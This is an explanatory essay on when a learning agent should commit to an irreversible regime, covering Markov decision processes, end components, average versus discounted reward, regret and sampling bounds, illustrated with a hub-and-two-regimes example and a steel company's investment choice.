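# When a learning agent should commit to a long-run regime it cannot easily leave

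## The choice and the model used to describe it

An agent commits to a long-run regime when, while still learning about its environment, it enters a way of operating that it cannot later leave, or can leave only by giving something up. The agent may be a firm, a robot or a computer program. It learns mostly by acting, and some of the most informative actions make other actions unavailable. Economists study this problem as irreversible investment. In reinforcement learning, where programs learn from rewards by trial and error, the problem arises whenever a program can enter a region of its environment from which it cannot return.

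One example is a steel company deciding whether to build a plant. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, observes that a steel plant can only make steel, so if demand for steel falls, other steelmakers will pay little for the plant. The decision is hard because the company cannot get its money back after building, and it could instead wait and learn more about prices. If it had to build now or never, it could just compare expected income with cost.

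Robots face the same choice more literally. *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (Yu and Heidt, 2026) mentions a robot that goes down a steep slope and cannot climb back up. If the slope lies at the end of one of two corridors, the choice of corridor determines where the robot will work from then on, and it may have to choose before it knows what either place is like.

### A hub and two regimes

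A small invented example illustrates most of the difficulty. An agent starts in a hub, where it receives a reward of 0.4 for each step it stays. It can leave for regime A or regime B, but entering either is final. A gives a reward of 0.5 per step. B gives 0.9 per step if it is good and 0.2 if it is bad, and at the start the two are equally likely. At each step in the hub, the agent also receives a signal that B is "good" or "bad", which is correct 80% of the time.

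For the steel company, the hub is the old mill, A is a proven type of furnace, and B is an untried process. The signals are news from other firms' pilot plants, which is useful but sometimes wrong.

### States, policies and beliefs

The standard model for such problems is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means the next state is assumed to depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. In the example, the states are the hub, A and B. In the hub the agent can wait, enter A or enter B; in A and B it can only carry on. A regime is the set of states and actions that the agent keeps using permanently once it has settled. A region that allows this is called an end component.

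A policy is a rule for choosing the agent's actions. The simplest policies depend only on the current state. They are of little use in the hub because they can only make the agent wait forever, go through a door at once, or choose at random at every step. A learning agent needs a policy that also depends on the history, such as "enter B as soon as the good signals outnumber the bad ones by two".

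What the agent lacks is knowledge of which MDP it is in. There are two candidates, with the same doors and different pay behind one of them. Its belief is the probability it currently gives to each. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes the usual way to keep a belief up to date: after each observation, the agent multiplies the probability of each candidate by the chance of that observation under it, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. In the hub the whole belief is a single number p, the probability that B is good, and a good signal changes it to

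p′ = 0.8p / (0.8p + 0.2(1 − p)).

If p starts at 0.5, one good signal raises it to 0.8 and a second raises it to 0.94, while a bad first signal lowers it to 0.2. A good signal and a bad one cancel exactly, so the agent only needs to remember the number of good signals minus the number of bad ones.

The survey then treats the belief as part of the state, a step on which much of the theory depends. The agent's state is no longer just "in the hub" but "in the hub with p = 0.8", and the agent can calculate the chance of moving from there to "in the hub with p = 0.94". This turns a problem with unknown parts into an ordinary MDP with known parts, whose best policy weighs both an action's reward and the information it provides. But if every state can lead to every other, an MDP with n states can grow to nᵗ combinations of state and belief after t steps, which rules out exact solutions for most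 real problems. The hub problem avoids this growth because one running count captures all the information from the signals.

### Two ways to score a long future

Comparing policies that run forever requires reducing each policy's endless stream of rewards to a single number. The discounted total is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + ⋯, where the discount factor γ is below 1 and multiplies each reward once for every step of delay. The long-run average reward is the limit of the average of the first N rewards as N grows. Zurek and Chen (2024), in *Span-Based Optimal Sample Complexity for Weakly Communicating and General Average Reward MDPs*, note that the first 1/(1 − γ) steps dominate the discounted total. When γ = 0.99, these are the first 100 steps.

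The long-run average and the discounted total can rank the same choices differently. Suppose one corridor leads at once to a place that gives a reward of 0.5 per step, and another takes 20 unrewarded steps to reach a place that gives 0.9. The long-run average is always higher for the second. The discounted total is higher for the second only if γ²⁰ × 0.9 exceeds 0.5, which requires a discount factor γ above about 0.97. An agent with a lower discount factor settles in the nearer place, permanently if it cannot get back out.

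When the discount factor γ is close enough to 1, any policy that is best by the discounted total is also best by the average, a result that *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) relies on. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) objects that in practice γ must be very close to 1, and that discounted solutions depend on where the agent starts, which is awkward in a task that never ends. The second objection is weaker when some choices are irreversible, because the best long-run average then depends on the starting state too.

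The average also has a weakness, because it ignores any finite delay. Waiting in the hub for ten steps, or even ten million, leaves it unchanged. With γ = 0.99, ten steps of waiting lower the value of entering B from 0.55 a step to about 0.536, not counting the value of anything the agent learns in that time. So the average is the natural measure of where an agent ends up, but some form of discounting is needed to measure what it gave up on the way.

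By the long-run average, the choices in the hub compare as follows.

| What the agent does | If B is good | If B is bad | At even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in the hub forever | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Enters A at once | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Enters B at once | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| Learns B's type, then enters the better regime | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.70 |

If the agent has to commit at once, its best choice is B, worth an average of 0.55 a step. If it knew B's type first, it would take B when B is good and A when B is bad, for an average of 0.70. The difference, 0.15 a step, is the most that evidence about B could be worth. If p is the probability that B is good, B is the better choice when 0.9p + 0.2(1 − p) is more than 0.5, which means p above 3/7, or about 0.43. Even odds are just above that threshold, and one bad signal moves p well below it.

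Half of the agents that enter B at once earn 0.9 permanently and the other half earn 0.2, so none earns the average of 0.55. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) warns that the average over many runs can differ from the result of a single long run. In its example, a delivery robot earns 100 points per delivery and loses 1 per step. A direct route is only 10 steps long, but the robot has to cross a crowd, and on average somebody there wrecks it once in every hundred trips. A safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route averages about 89 points per trip, compared with 80 for the safe route. But a robot that always takes the direct route makes 99 deliveries on average and then earns nothing more, for a total of about 8,900 points. A robot on the safe route passes that total on its 112th trip.

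The long-run average handles the delivery robot correctly because it assigns the direct route a value of zero. It doesn't help with the gamble on B, because it still averages over the two possibilities for B. The 3/7 threshold is therefore right for an agent that cares only about expected reward, but an agent that also cares about the risk of getting 0.2 forever could reasonably require better odds.

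### Regret

Regret is how much less reward an agent earns than a reference policy would over the same number of steps. The reference is usually the best policy for the true environment. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) instead compares the agent with a mentor, who need not be perfect. Either way, an agent learns successfully if its regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, so that its average regret per step shrinks towards zero.

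An agent that enters B at once cannot guarantee this. If B is bad, it loses 0.3 per step compared with an agent that took A, or 300 after 1,000 steps and 3,000 after 10,000, and nothing it learns later will help. Plaut and colleagues point out that nearly all of learning theory assumes an agent can recover from any error, so its algorithms are free to try everything.

Some theorists keep their guarantees by using a weaker standard, which asks only whether the agent did as well as possible from the states it actually reached. By that standard, an agent stuck in a bad B has no regret, since every action available to it yields 0.2. Plaut and colleagues object that this leaves out the decision that mattered, and they seem to be right. For questions about commitment, the reference policy has to start in the hub too.

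In *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?*, Saligrama (2026) measures regret against an oracle that knows the environment. The controller must stay within safety limits while it learns. It commits when it takes the first action that leaves no safe way to continue under some alternative model of the environment. It needs evidence against that alternative before it acts, because the observation that the action produces comes too late to justify the action. The first payment in B also comes too late, since the agent learns from it exactly which kind of B it has entered but can't act on that information.

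### Final steps, expensive steps and promises

A step that an agent cannot undo deserves this much care only if the regions on either side of it differ in the best long-run reward they allow. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) calls an MDP with such a difference "irrecoverable". It gives mixing cream into coffee as an example of an irreversible step that few people want to undo.

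Many steps that seem final can be undone at a cost. In *Optimal Investment with Costly Reversibility*, Abel and Eberly define this case as one where a firm can buy equipment at one price and sell it at a lower one. The investment is fully reversible if the two prices are equal and irreversible if the selling price is zero. Most investments lie in between. Pindyck mentions trucks and computers, which lose much of their resale value even when new, and workers, whom firms pay to hire, train and dismiss.

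*Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (Chowdhury, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with two small robot problems, measuring time in short blocks of actions. In the first, the direct path to a goal takes 10 blocks but crosses thin ice, where half the time the robot falls through and loses the whole 50-block episode. The direct path takes 30 blocks on average, so a 20-block detour is better. In the second, two doors each lead to the goal in 10 blocks, but one is locked, and a robot that tries the locked door first has to walk 8 extra blocks. Guessing takes 14 blocks on average. Visiting a switch that shows which door is locked adds 2 blocks, so looking first takes 12. Looking first is faster whenever the extra walk is longer than 4 blocks. If a wrong guess lost the whole episode, as falling through the ice does, guessing would take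 30 blocks on average, and looking first would save 18 blocks instead of 2.

How much the distinction matters also depends on how one scores future rewards. Suppose the agent could leave B for A by incurring a one-time exit cost. Any finite exit cost has no effect on the long-run average, so the agent should enter B, observe its reward, and leave if the reward is 0.2. It will then average 0.70, as if it had known B's reward in advance. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, moving from 0.2 to 0.5 gains 0.3 per step over an effective horizon of 100 steps, or 30 in total. If the exit cost is more than 30, the agent is locked in, in the sense that it will stay in a bad B even though it could leave for a better regime.

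A firm's exit costs are hard to read off its accounts. According to 虎嗅网's *西方发起第二轮纯电竞争* (2026), a Chinese trade-press article on Western carmakers, Ford cancelled several electric models, took charges of about $19.5 billion and stopped building its F-150 Lightning pickup, while going ahead with a cheaper electric truck for 2027. Across the industry, such charges consist mainly of write-downs, cancelled projects, compensation to suppliers and restructuring. Exit costs include only those the firm would have avoided by carrying on, such as payments to suppliers for breaking a contract. They exclude write-downs, which record money already lost.

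In research on teams of agents, "commitment" has a different meaning: a promise. Zhang, Singh and Durfee (2017), in *Minimizing Maximum Regret in Commitment Constrained Sequential Decision Making*, consider an agent that promises to free a tool by a certain time so that another agent can plan around it. The promise specifies a set of states, a deadline and a probability. Whichever of the possible environments the agent is in, its policy must put it in one of those states at the deadline with at least that probability. In their simplest example, the agent can move back and forth between two states and has promised to be in the first one at the end. It may spend most of its time in the second if the rewards there turn out to be higher, provided that it returns in time. Such a promise limits the policies the agent may follow but doesn't change which states it can reach, whereas entering A or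 B cuts off later options even if no one is relying on the agent.

In the hub, the agent knows from the start that both doors are final. If it hadn't been told, how could it find out which regions it can leave? How much is it worth to stay in the hub at 0.4 a step to choose later with better information (the hub's option value)? After how many signals should the agent stop learning and go through a door? And what should it do if the hub gives no signals, so that it can recognise a bad B as a trap only from inside?

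## How to find the regions an agent can stay in and those it cannot leave

An agent can work out which moves are irreversible, without being told, from a list of the states that could follow each action in each state. Theorists call this list the support. It doesn't include rewards or probabilities.

In the hub example so far, each place was a single state. Now suppose each place has two states, with h1 and h2 in the hub, a1 and a2 in region A, and b1 and b2 in region B. In every state the agent can wait or walk to the other state of the pair. It can also take a door from h1 to a1 or from h2 to b1. The rewards are still 0.4 per step in the hub, 0.5 in A, and 0.9 or 0.2 in B.

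### End components

An end component is a set of states together with one or more actions for each of them. Bansal and Singh (2025), in *INTERLEAVE*, give two conditions. The set must be self-contained, meaning none of its actions can lead outside it. It must also be strongly connected, meaning the agent can get from each of its states to every other using only those actions. The hub meets both conditions if the only actions included are waiting and walking within it, but it is no longer self-contained if the door to A is included. The state h1 is also an end component by itself, with waiting as its only action.

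Each of the three places therefore contains three sets of states in which the agent can stay: each of the two states alone, and both together. *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2025) notes that when two end components share a state, their union is also an end component. Overlapping components can therefore be merged until none overlap. A maximal end component is one that is not part of a larger end component, and each state belongs to at most one maximal end component. The three in the example are the hub, A and B, each with all its waiting and walking.

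A bottom component is a maximal end component from which the agent cannot reach any other. A and B are bottom components, but the hub is not. *Maximizing the Conditional Expected Reward for Reaching the Goal* (2017) collapses each maximal end component into a single state, so a bottom component becomes a state that no action leaves.

### Why every agent settles in an end component

End components are useful because, whatever policy an agent follows, the states it visits infinitely often form an end component with probability 1. Courcoubetis and Yannakakis proved this in 1995, as did de Alfaro in 1997. The policy may be randomized and may depend on the whole history, so the theorem covers agents that are still learning.

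If the agent takes an action infinitely often, and that action has a 1% chance of leading to a state x, then with probability 1 the agent reaches x infinitely often. So the set of states the agent keeps visiting includes every state that its infinitely repeated actions could lead to, which makes the set self-contained. The set is also strongly connected, because after some point the agent visits only states in the set and keeps returning to each of them.

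The end components are therefore the only regimes the agent can settle in, whatever learning rule it uses. *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes* (Raskin and Sankur, 2018) states the theorem as if the agent always settled in a maximal end component. This is too strong, because an agent that waits in h1 forever has settled in a smaller one.

Inside a maximal component, the agent can get back to any state it has left, given enough time. After an action takes it out of the component, there is always some chance that it will never return, whatever it does next. If it could guarantee its return, the states along the way back would already belong to the component. Actions that can lead out of a maximal component therefore deserve special care. In the example, these are the two doors.

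### Finding the components

The standard algorithm follows the definition closely:

1. Divide the states into strongly connected parts, so that within each part every state can reach every other.
2. In each part, delete every action that has any chance of leading out of it, and drop any state that has no actions left.
3. If this deleted anything, go back to step 1 with what remains. Otherwise, the parts are the maximal end components.

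On the map above, the algorithm finds three parts, deletes the two doors, and finds nothing more to delete on the next pass. Repeating the passes matters when an action can have more than one outcome. Suppose the floor in the hub is weak, so that walking from h2 to h1 ends in a1 one time in a hundred. On the first pass, h1 and h2 still form one part because each can reach the other, but the algorithm deletes the risky walk along with the doors. On the second pass, h2 can no longer reach h1, so the two states are separate parts and the algorithm also deletes the walk from h1 to h2. This leaves two maximal components in the hub, each with one state. The agent can wait forever in h1 or in h2, but if it keeps walking between them, it will eventually end up in A. If waiting were impossible, the algorithm would drop both states, and the agent could only pass through the hub.

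The components are usually easy to compute for a map that fits in memory. *Near-Linear Time Algorithms for Streett Objectives in Graphs and MDPs* (2019) describes an algorithm whose expected running time grows almost in proportion to the number of transitions. The computation is still hard for models too large to list state by state, which engineers often use to check the designs of protocols and other systems. Bansal and Singh gave the standard algorithm four minutes for each of 368 such models, and it finished 149. Their version deletes an action as soon as it turns out to lead somewhere with no path back, instead of waiting until it has found all the parts. It finished 19 more models and was on average 3.81 times as fast on the 149.

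### Choosing where to end up on a known map

If the agent knows the whole MDP, including rewards and probabilities, the components split its problem in two. Ashok, Chatterjee and colleagues (2017), in *Value Iteration for Long-run Average Reward in Markov Decision Processes*, use the formula

v(s) = max over policies of Σ P(the agent ends up staying in M) × v(M).

Here s is the starting state, the sum runs over the maximal components M, and v(M) is the best average reward available to an agent that never leaves M. This value is the same for every state in M, because the agent can reach any of them from any other and a finite walk does not affect the average.

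The agent can therefore calculate v(M) for each component separately, ignoring everything outside it. It then treats each component as a single point where it either stays, for v(M) per step, or takes an exit. Yu and Heidt model this choice as an optimal stopping problem, where "stop" means settling in the component. If an exit is better, the agent goes to the state with that exit and takes it. Zurek and Chen (2025), in *Faster Fixed-Point Methods for Multichain MDPs*, call this the navigation part of the problem and develop algorithms that solve it faster.

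If B is good, the three components are worth 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9, and the agent should go to B. The probabilities in the formula matter when an exit is unreliable. Suppose the door to B leads to A 30% of the time. Taking it is worth 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78 if B is good, which is still more than the 0.5 from A. If B is bad, taking it is worth 0.29, which is less than staying in the hub.

A learning agent has to estimate v(M) separately within each component. But the map is the same whether B is good or bad, so the agent can list its possible regimes before it knows how much reward each one gives. Yu and Heidt add that their own decomposition, which also depends only on the map, stays valid when rewards or probabilities change, as long as the same transitions remain possible. For example, a steel company that has worked out which of its options are final does not have to redo that work when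 the price of steel falls.

### A way back from B

We now add one action in b2, climbing, which returns the agent to h1 with probability 0.01 and otherwise leaves it in b2. For the steel company, climbing could mean looking for a buyer for the new plant, with a 1% chance of finding one each month.

The algorithm now puts the hub and B in the same strongly connected part. The door from h2 to b1 no longer leads out of that part, so the algorithm removes only the door to A. This leaves two maximal end components, {h1, h2, b1, b2} and {a1, a2}. B is still an end component, since the agent can stay there by never taking the climb, but it is no longer maximal. The agent can now return to the hub after entering B, but it still cannot leave A.

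An end component is a region where the agent can stay, which is easy to confuse with a region it can't leave. In the example, the hub, A and B are all end components, but the agent can leave the hub and can't leave A. It can also leave B when the climb is available, though slowly.

The map shows that the agent can leave B, but not how long leaving takes. The climb takes 100 tries on average. The probability that the agent is still in B is 37% after 100 tries and 5% after 300. Suppose that B is worse than A and that climbing earns nothing. The climb doesn't affect the long-run average, because no finite loss of reward on the way out does, but it lowers the discounted total. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, staying in B is worth 20, and climbing until the agent reaches A is worth about 25. If the climb always worked on the first try, it would be worth about 50. With γ = 0.98, staying is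 worth 10 and climbing only about 8, so the agent is locked into B for good even though the map shows an exit. The two options are worth the same at a discount factor of about 0.985.

One measure of this slowness is the diameter, which Zurek and Chen define as the average number of steps between the two states that are farthest apart, when the agent travels as fast as it can. For the hub and B together it is 102 steps, from b1 to h2: one step to b2, 100 to climb out, and one more to h2. For the whole map it is infinite, because no route leads out of A. An agent can tell from the components whether a mistake is reversible, but it needs something like the diameter to tell whether reversing it would take too long.

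The number of maximal components also helps classify whole environments. In the terms used by Ashok, Chatterjee and colleagues, an MDP is communicating if all its states and actions form a single maximal component. It is weakly communicating if it has one maximal component plus some states that the agent can only pass through. It is multichain if it has two or more maximal components. In a weakly communicating MDP, the best long-run average is the same from every starting state, so an early mistake never lowers the best average the agent can still achieve. In a multichain MDP, the best average can depend on where the agent starts, and therefore on which irreversible moves it has already made.

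| Version of the map | Maximal end components | Bottom components | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both doors final | Hub; A; B | A; B | Multichain |
| Both doors final, weak floor in the hub | h1; h2; A; B | A; B | Multichain |
| Climb out of B | Hub and B together; A | A | Multichain |
| Climbs out of both A and B | All six states together | All six states together | Communicating |

Zurek and Chen use "multichain" more broadly, for any MDP where some policy can settle in more than one place, depending on where the agent starts. By that definition, even the last map in the table is multichain, because an agent that follows the policy "always wait" stays wherever it starts. Only the narrower sense implies that the agent can take steps it can't undo.

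### What the agent has to know

*Limit-sure Winning in Team Games without Shared Randomness* (2026) points out that end components depend only on the support, meaning which transitions have nonzero probability. An agent can therefore estimate the probabilities badly and still find the right components, as long as it knows which ones are nonzero. For example, a climb joins B to the hub whether it works one time in a hundred or one time in a million.

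Long-run rewards depend on the probabilities, but small errors in the probabilities have little effect if the support is right. Křetínský, Pérez and Raskin (2018), in *Learning-Based Mean-Payoff Optimization in an Unknown MDP under Omega-Regular Constraints*, show that a policy that is optimal for a slightly wrong model is nearly optimal in the true environment. For their guarantee to hold with six states, probabilities no smaller than 0.01 and a tolerated loss of 0.1 a step, each probability has to be right to within about 7 in a million. Agarwal, Guha and colleagues (2022), in *PAC Statistical Model Checking of Mean Payoff in Discrete- and Continuous-Time MDP*, consider such advance guarantees far too conservative to be practical, and instead calculate the remaining error from the samples they have.

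A mistake about the support (which transitions have nonzero probability), however, can change the best long-run average a lot even when the probability involved is tiny. An agent in a bad B can average at most 0.2 in the long run if the climb never works, but up to 0.5 if it works one time in a million. These two environments differ by only a millionth in one probability, so they look the same for a very long time.

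An agent can learn about the support by trying actions. One successful climb proves that B has an exit, but a failed climb doesn't prove that it has none. Chatterjee and colleagues use decks of cards to show when certainty is possible. If one card is missing from a deck of 52, a player who keeps drawing a card and shuffling it back will eventually see the other 51 and know which one is missing. If the deck instead has a duplicate of one card, every card can still be drawn and only the probabilities change, so the player can compare how often each card turns up but can never be certain which one is duplicated. If B has no exit, the agent can never be certain of that, unlike the player with the missing card, because everything it observes could also happen in a B with an exit.

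The agent can still reach a useful level of confidence if it knows that no possible transition is too rare. Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019), in *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*, assume a known minimum, p_min, for the probability of every transition that can happen. If an action has an exit, each try reveals it with a probability of at least p_min, so n tries all miss it with a probability of at most (1 − p_min)ⁿ. To keep this below a tolerance δ, the agent needs

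n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − p_min).

With p_min = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, that means 299 tries.

The 5% is the chance of missing an exit that exists. The probability that an exit exists after 299 failures also depends on what the agent believed beforehand. If an exit would have a probability of 0.01 on each try, an agent that started at even odds should now believe there is about a 5% chance that one exists. An agent that started out 90% sure should still put the chance at about 31%.

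Getting the whole map right takes more tries, because there are more transitions to miss. Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger divide the tolerance among all the actions and all the transitions each action could have, of which there are at most 1/p_min. The map with the climb out of B has 15 actions, so each would need a little over 1,000 tries, or about 15,000 in all. In their experiments, they compared a program that knew only p_min with one that also knew how many different next states each action has. This extra knowledge is only slightly weaker than knowing the whole map, since a program can keep sampling until it has found all the next states. Each program had 30 minutes on each of 16 models to estimate the probability of reaching a goal. With the extra knowledge, the program narrowed the answer to a range of less than 0.1 on all 16 models. With only p_min, it did so on 6, and on 5 others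 it learned nothing useful.

Without any p_min, no number of tries fixed in advance is enough. Akshay, Bansal and Mahla (2026), in *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs*, prove this with a three-state example in which the middle state loops back to itself except for a rare transition to the goal. Until a program has seen that transition, it can't distinguish this environment from one where the goal is out of reach. The number of samples it needs grows without limit as the transition gets rarer. For the climb out of B, 299 tries are enough if the climb works at least one time in a hundred, but the agent needs about 30,000 at one in ten thousand and about 3 million at one in a million.

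For some tasks, this sampling requirement is unavoidable even with a good simulator. In *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives*, Wagner, Witzman and Ong (2025) study agents that must keep returning to certain states forever, such as a robot that has to return to its charging station. Their algorithm first identifies the maximal components from samples, then solves the collapsed problem. The number of samples it needs for each action includes a term proportional to 1/p, where p is the smallest probability among certain transitions inside the components. They prove that no method can avoid this term.

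Whether an agent can know p_min depends on where its environment comes from. Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger mention chemical reactions, where scientists usually know limits on the rates, and models written in a formal language, where a program can read the limit from the text. An agent that has narrowed its environment to a finite list of fully specified candidates can also use the smallest nonzero probability in any of them as p_min. A company entering a new market has no such source. It can assume a minimum, but then it should be no more confident that it has found every exit than it is in that assumption.

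All these counts also assume that the agent can repeat an action as often as it likes. The programs described above can, because they work with simulations they can restart. Zurek and Chen studied learning with a simulator because an agent that learns from a single run may get caught in a low-reward region. In the hub, the agent can wait and walk 299 times, but it can take only one door, once. To find out whether B has a way back, it has to go in or rely on someone else's knowledge, such as a designer's labels for the actions it can undo.

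## Learning inside one region before moving to the next

An agent can go through a final door only once, but inside a region where it can get from every state to every other, it can try each action as often as it likes. If an action turns out badly, the agent can go back and try another, and the detour doesn't affect its long-run average. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* requires the best long-run average to be the same from every state, because a learner's regret could otherwise grow in proportion to the number of steps, as it does when the agent is stuck in a bad region B.

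Regret can grow far more slowly when the agent can always reach every state. *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025) describes an algorithm whose regret after T steps is about K ln T in every communicating environment (one with no final moves). The constant K is larger in environments that are harder to learn, and Boone and Maillard had already proved that no reasonable algorithm can do better. If K is 10, regret is about 69 after 1,000 steps and about 138 after a million, compared with 300 and 300,000 for an agent stuck in a bad B.

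### Exploring first, then optimising

Křetínský and colleagues begin with an agent inside a single end component. The agent knows the support and a minimum probability for every possible transition, but not the actual probabilities or the rewards. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent sees the reward of a transition when it makes that transition. Their first strategy has two phases:

1. For a fixed number of steps, the agent chooses actions at random, counts where each action leads and records the rewards.
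2. It calculates the best policy for the model it has estimated, and follows that policy forever.

For any tolerated loss ε and error probability δ, one can calculate a first-phase length that brings the agent's long-run average within ε of the best possible with probability at least 1 − δ. The strategy needs only finite memory, because the agent stops counting when the first phase ends.

Suppose a machine has two settings, one that succeeds 50% of the time and one that succeeds 60%. An agent that tries each setting 100 times has about an 8% chance of ranking them wrongly. With 300 tries each, the chance is about 0.7%. It never reaches zero, and an agent that ranks them wrongly and then stops learning will keep the worse setting forever. Křetínský and colleagues prove that every finite-memory strategy has this weakness. For each one there is an environment where it has some chance of ending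 up more than a given margin ε below the best average, and an environment where it very probably misses the exact optimum.

Their second strategy never stops learning. It alternates between exploring and following the policy that currently looks best, with both phases growing longer over time. Suppose that in round i the agent spends i steps testing the two settings and then i² steps using the one that has done better so far. Testing takes up 12.5% of the first 10 rounds, 1.5% of the first 100 and 0.15% of the first 1,000, so its effect on the average shrinks to zero. The agent also gathers evidence fast enough that it picks the wrong setting in fewer than 18 rounds on average over the whole infinite run. After the last of these rounds, it uses the better setting whenever it isn't testing, and its average approaches 0.6. Křetínský and colleagues choose the phase lengths more carefully, so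 that the same argument works in any single end component. The agent then achieves the best possible average with probability 1, as if it had known the environment from the start. This takes unlimited memory, since the counts keep growing.

Both guarantees describe behavior in the limit. The length of the first phase grows exponentially with the number of states, because an agent that moves at random may almost never reach some of them. In a corridor of 20 rooms, where each room has one door that leads on and one that leads back to the start, an agent that picks doors at random reaches the end about once in a million attempts. An agent that discounts future rewards would need a better way to explore.

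### A requirement that forces a choice

Designers often want an agent to meet a requirement as well as earn rewards. For example, a robot might have to keep returning to its charger. A parity objective is a general way to write such requirements. The designer gives each state a number, and the agent meets the objective if the lowest number it sees infinitely often is even. If the charger is numbered 0 and every other state is numbered 1, the robot meets the objective exactly when it returns to the charger infinitely often.

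Křetínský and colleagues use a parity objective to show that a requirement can force an agent to commit even when no move is final. Their example has five states, a middle one and a pair on either side, and the agent can travel between all of them. Each state has a number, and the agent meets the objective if the lowest number it sees infinitely often is even. The middle state has the number 1, and the lowest number on each side is even and greater than 1. An agent that keeps returning to the middle therefore fails, so the agent must eventually leave the middle for good and stay on one side.

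A steel company would be in this position if it could convert its plant between two processes as often as it liked, but had promised its lenders that it would eventually stop. It has no deadline, but however long it compares the processes, there is some chance that it will settle on the worse one. It can then go on learning about the process it has kept, but it will never find out whether the other was better.

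No strategy can remove this chance of error, even with unlimited memory. Křetínský and colleagues prove that an agent can guarantee at most a near-optimal average with high probability. Without the requirement, their alternating strategy would achieve the optimum with probability 1 in the same five states. The requirement alone creates the need to commit, so an agent that only checked the map for irreversible moves would miss that need.

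In such cases, the agent first explores for a fixed time and estimates the value of each acceptable side. It then tries to reach the best one within a second time limit, and optimises there. The three steps share the allowed error. If the total is 4%, the agent may have a 1% chance of estimating badly, a 1% chance of not arriving in time and a 1% chance of doing poorly after it arrives, leaving 1% unused. If the estimates fail or the agent doesn't arrive in time, it stops optimising and only meets the requirement.

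A very strict requirement can also reduce reward by forcing the agent to abandon a good action. Suppose one action is safe and always meets the requirement, while another earns more reward but leads to a required state only half the time. An agent that always uses the higher-reward action will reach the required state infinitely often with probability 1. But an endless series of failures is still possible, and Křetínský and colleagues also consider requirements that must hold in every possible run. For these, their agent uses the higher-reward action in longer and longer blocks, and switches permanently to the safe action if a whole block passes without a visit to the required state. With blocks of 10 attempts, then 11, then 12 and so on, the chance that it ever switches is below 0.2%. If the requirement only has to hold with probability 1, the agent never needs to switch and can achieve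 the optimum with probability 1.

### Which region to aim for

Křetínský and colleagues extend their results to environments with several maximal components. The agent's average will very probably be close to the best possible in whichever component it ends up staying in, provided the requirement can be met there. The guarantee doesn't cover which component the agent ends up in. It holds even for an agent stuck in a bad B, as does the weaker standard of regret that Plaut and colleagues reject.

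They leave the choice of component open but suggest two policies. The simplest is to head for a bottom component, which the agent cannot leave by accident. In the hub, the agent would take a door without waiting for signals. Alternatively, the agent can estimate what its current component is worth, stay if that is good enough, and otherwise move on to look for a better one.

An agent has to start learning again in each new component it enters. Suppose there are ten components in a row, and in each one the agent has a 5% chance of failing, after which it stops optimising and drifts down to an eleventh. About 40% of runs would end in the eleventh component, and in all of those the agent would have stopped optimising. The guarantee for that component would be false, even though the failure rate was only 5% in each of the others.

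In their conclusion, Křetínský and colleagues propose treating the choice of component as a Canadian traveller problem, which Papadimitriou and Yannakakis introduced in 1991. A traveller has a map, but some roads may be blocked, and the traveller finds out only on reaching one end of a blocked road. Suppose a 5 km route has a bridge after 4 km, and the only other route is 12 km long. If the bridge is closed, the traveller has to walk back 4 km and take the long route, for a total of 20 km. If the chance of closure is 30%, a traveller who tries the bridge first walks 9.5 km on average, which is less than the 12 km of the long route. If the chance is above about 47%, taking the long route from the start is shorter on average.

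The problem becomes very hard when many roads are uncertain. *Complexity of Canadian Traveler Problem Variants* (2012) proves that it is PSPACE-complete when each road has a known probability of being blocked, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory but unlimited time. Even finding the best first move is this hard, partly because the best move can depend on every road the traveller has checked, and 20 roads can be open or blocked in about a million combinations. Some special cases are easier. *Canadian Traveller Problems in Temporal Graphs* (2024) describes a version by Bar-Noy and Schieber in which an adversary blocks the roads. A computer can solve that version in polynomial time if the number of blocked roads has a fixed limit.

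The comparison fits in that an agent, like the traveller, learns what a place is like only when it arrives. But the traveller can walk back, and an agent that leaves a maximal component may never return. This can make the agent's problem easier. Suppose it can never re-enter a component, it knows the probabilities of the exits, and what it learns in one component tells it nothing about the others. It can then work backwards from the bottom components with the formula

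W(M) = expected value of max(v(M), W of the best exit from M).

Here v(M) is the average reward from staying in M, which the agent learns after entering, and W(M) is what M is worth before the agent enters. If an exit can lead to several components, its W is the average of their W values, weighted by the probability of reaching each one.

For example, suppose the hub gives no signals but has a third door, to a region C that gives 0.3 or 0.7 per step with equal probability. C has an exit to a region D, which gives 0.5. The average reward for staying in C is 0.5, less than the 0.55 for B. But an agent that gets 0.3 in C can move on to D, so C is worth 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.6, and the agent should choose C. If the agent could also learn about another region from the reward in C, it would have to remember what it had seen, and the calculation could become as hard as the traveller's.

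### Later work on the choice

Later researchers have solved parts of this problem under different assumptions. *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Specifications* (Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani, 2024) studies an agent in an unknown environment with several components, some of which meet a requirement. The agent knows only a lower bound on the nonzero transition probabilities. It first learns which transitions are possible, then works out which components are acceptable and learns how to reach one. Its regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of attempts, so its average loss per attempt is about ten times smaller over 10,000 attempts than over 100. But each attempt restarts from the same state, which is possible for a program in a simulator but not for a company that has built the wrong plant.

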